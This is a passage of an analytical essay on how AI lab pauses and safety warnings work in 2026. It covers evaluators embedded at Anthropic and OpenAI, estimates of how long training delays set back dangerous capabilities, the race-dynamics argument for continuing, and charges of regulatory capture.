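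Some readers thought the proposal had little content. Stephen Downes called OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it odd that the head of a leading lab would complain about the speed of AI. In his own summary, Altman says that limits can increase "as confidence in safety measures increases". If the developer's confidence is enough, it can raise its own limit, but if an independent body has to be confident, the proposal could stop a model that OpenAI wanted to build.

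Altman said in November that he and Brockman both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### How a warning gains force

Safety staff have the most direct influence because they run the tests and often know about a fault first. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace, and a rival will usually hire them. But managers decide a safety team's staffing and computing power, and they can change the rules it applies. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Staff who want to stop a model can no longer cite that pledge and have to persuade the people in charge.

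Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That decision would depend on what its leaders believe. Many of the staff who spoke to Mills already doubt that their company can safely release its newest models, but their doubts do not automatically lead to any action.

Directors can overrule managers if they learn of a danger in time and are willing to act on it. The wording of a company's mission statement can help them justify a costly refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the reference to safety from its mission statement and gave up almost three-quarters of nonprofit control in its restructuring. That fraction describes ownership better than control, because the foundation can still appoint and remove every director. Directors can also still block an unsafe model without the reference to safety, but they have one less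 text to cite when investors object.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company can discover things that managers would rather not publish. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He concedes that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who can publish without a veto, although the company can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

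Unlike a bank supervisor, who works for an authority that can order the bank to change, METR can only report what it finds. This is still a real power, since its reports have already led to public disagreement with Anthropic's own risk assessments, but managers can read a critical report and release the model anyway. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to let the government block dangerous releases, training runs and internal uses, which would give the evaluators' findings much more force.

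A resignation can attract attention quickly, as Coxon's did, but the person who resigns loses access to the unreleased models and any say in what happens to them. AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both labs have had several prominent departures over safety. If cautious people keep leaving, those who remain may be more comfortable with the risk. Open letters avoid this problem because the signatories keep their jobs. They are most effective when the signatories are also willing to stop work, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. The July letter contained no such threat, but the companies depended heavily on its signatories' work.

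### Six weeks or three days

Cautious critics welcomed Amodei's second essay but thought the delays were far too small. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between American labs, which is rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Lifland asks how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic keeps doing research while it waits, so it will have better methods when pretraining starts and can make up most of the lost time.

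The delay may still improve safety more than three days of research would. If 100 people work on alignment for the six weeks, they do about 11.5 person-years of work, and they may stay longer. Former capabilities researchers will need time to become useful in a new field, but their old teams also lose them.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the most rapid phase of AI progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay builds up because the wait applies again to each new model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

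The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years. Even with AI doing much of the research, he does not expect that anyone will know with high confidence, within a year or two, how to align superintelligence. By Amodei's own estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even his shorter slowdown could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

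They also disagree about what a government should limit. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to a cap on computing power for AI research but would prefer the government to block training or deployment when safeguards have not kept up, because that would give labs a reason to improve them. Lifland's group prefers the cap. Under Amodei's plan, someone has to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and Lifland thinks such judgements will be disputed because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A regulator could enforce a cap by counting chips, without judging safeguards, but the cap would slow even the most careful lab and would not reward it for better safeguards.

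### Urging restraint while racing

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The company tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also encourages them to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz thinks this would be a bad trade-off even if others did copy the practices, because those at the "top" of Amodei's "Race to the Top" are still far from adequate. He adds that a lab can influence its rivals from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote.

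Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly put its mission ahead of revenue. The November delays are evidence for this, but they do not address the complaint that the practices themselves fall short. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term costs to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

Others suspect that the labs give up less by pausing than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the same computers for the next stage of training. 刘 reports a similar doubt about OpenAI, that a lab could cite safety as the reason for a pause when a training run had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule this out from announcements alone, but embedded evaluators could if the lab lets them see its training schedule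 and publish what they find.

The opposite charge is that the labs exaggerate the danger to get rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Safety rules can protect large labs in this way. If mandatory tests and audits cost $20 million per model, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter but could ruin a small start-up.

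But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which small start-ups can't afford to train. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Even so, a rule can favour large companies even if its sponsors don't intend it to, especially if the government later extends it to weaker models. Sacks's charge is a reason to examine the details of a law, but it has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

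### Whether stopping alone helps

Both labs also say that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a hypothetical example in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good result, and dropping out gives 60%.

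The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous for everyone. If competition from Anthropic lowered both chances by 10 percentage points, to 70% and 50%, staying in would give 60%, the same as dropping out. Nobody has measured this effect. The calculation is also a stronger argument against dropping out for good than against a delay of a few weeks, which would lose a lab some of its lead but leave it in the race.

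Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had to stop for long while the other continued. Both paused some training in the summer, and OpenAI stopped again before Anthropic's delay in November. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and in September Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards for frontier AI. Amodei wants legislation for the same reason.

The US government has so far been reluctant to impose a slowdown. Condon reports that in September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump afterwards told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The delays of 2026 therefore remained voluntary, and each company could end its own whenever its managers decided they had done enough.
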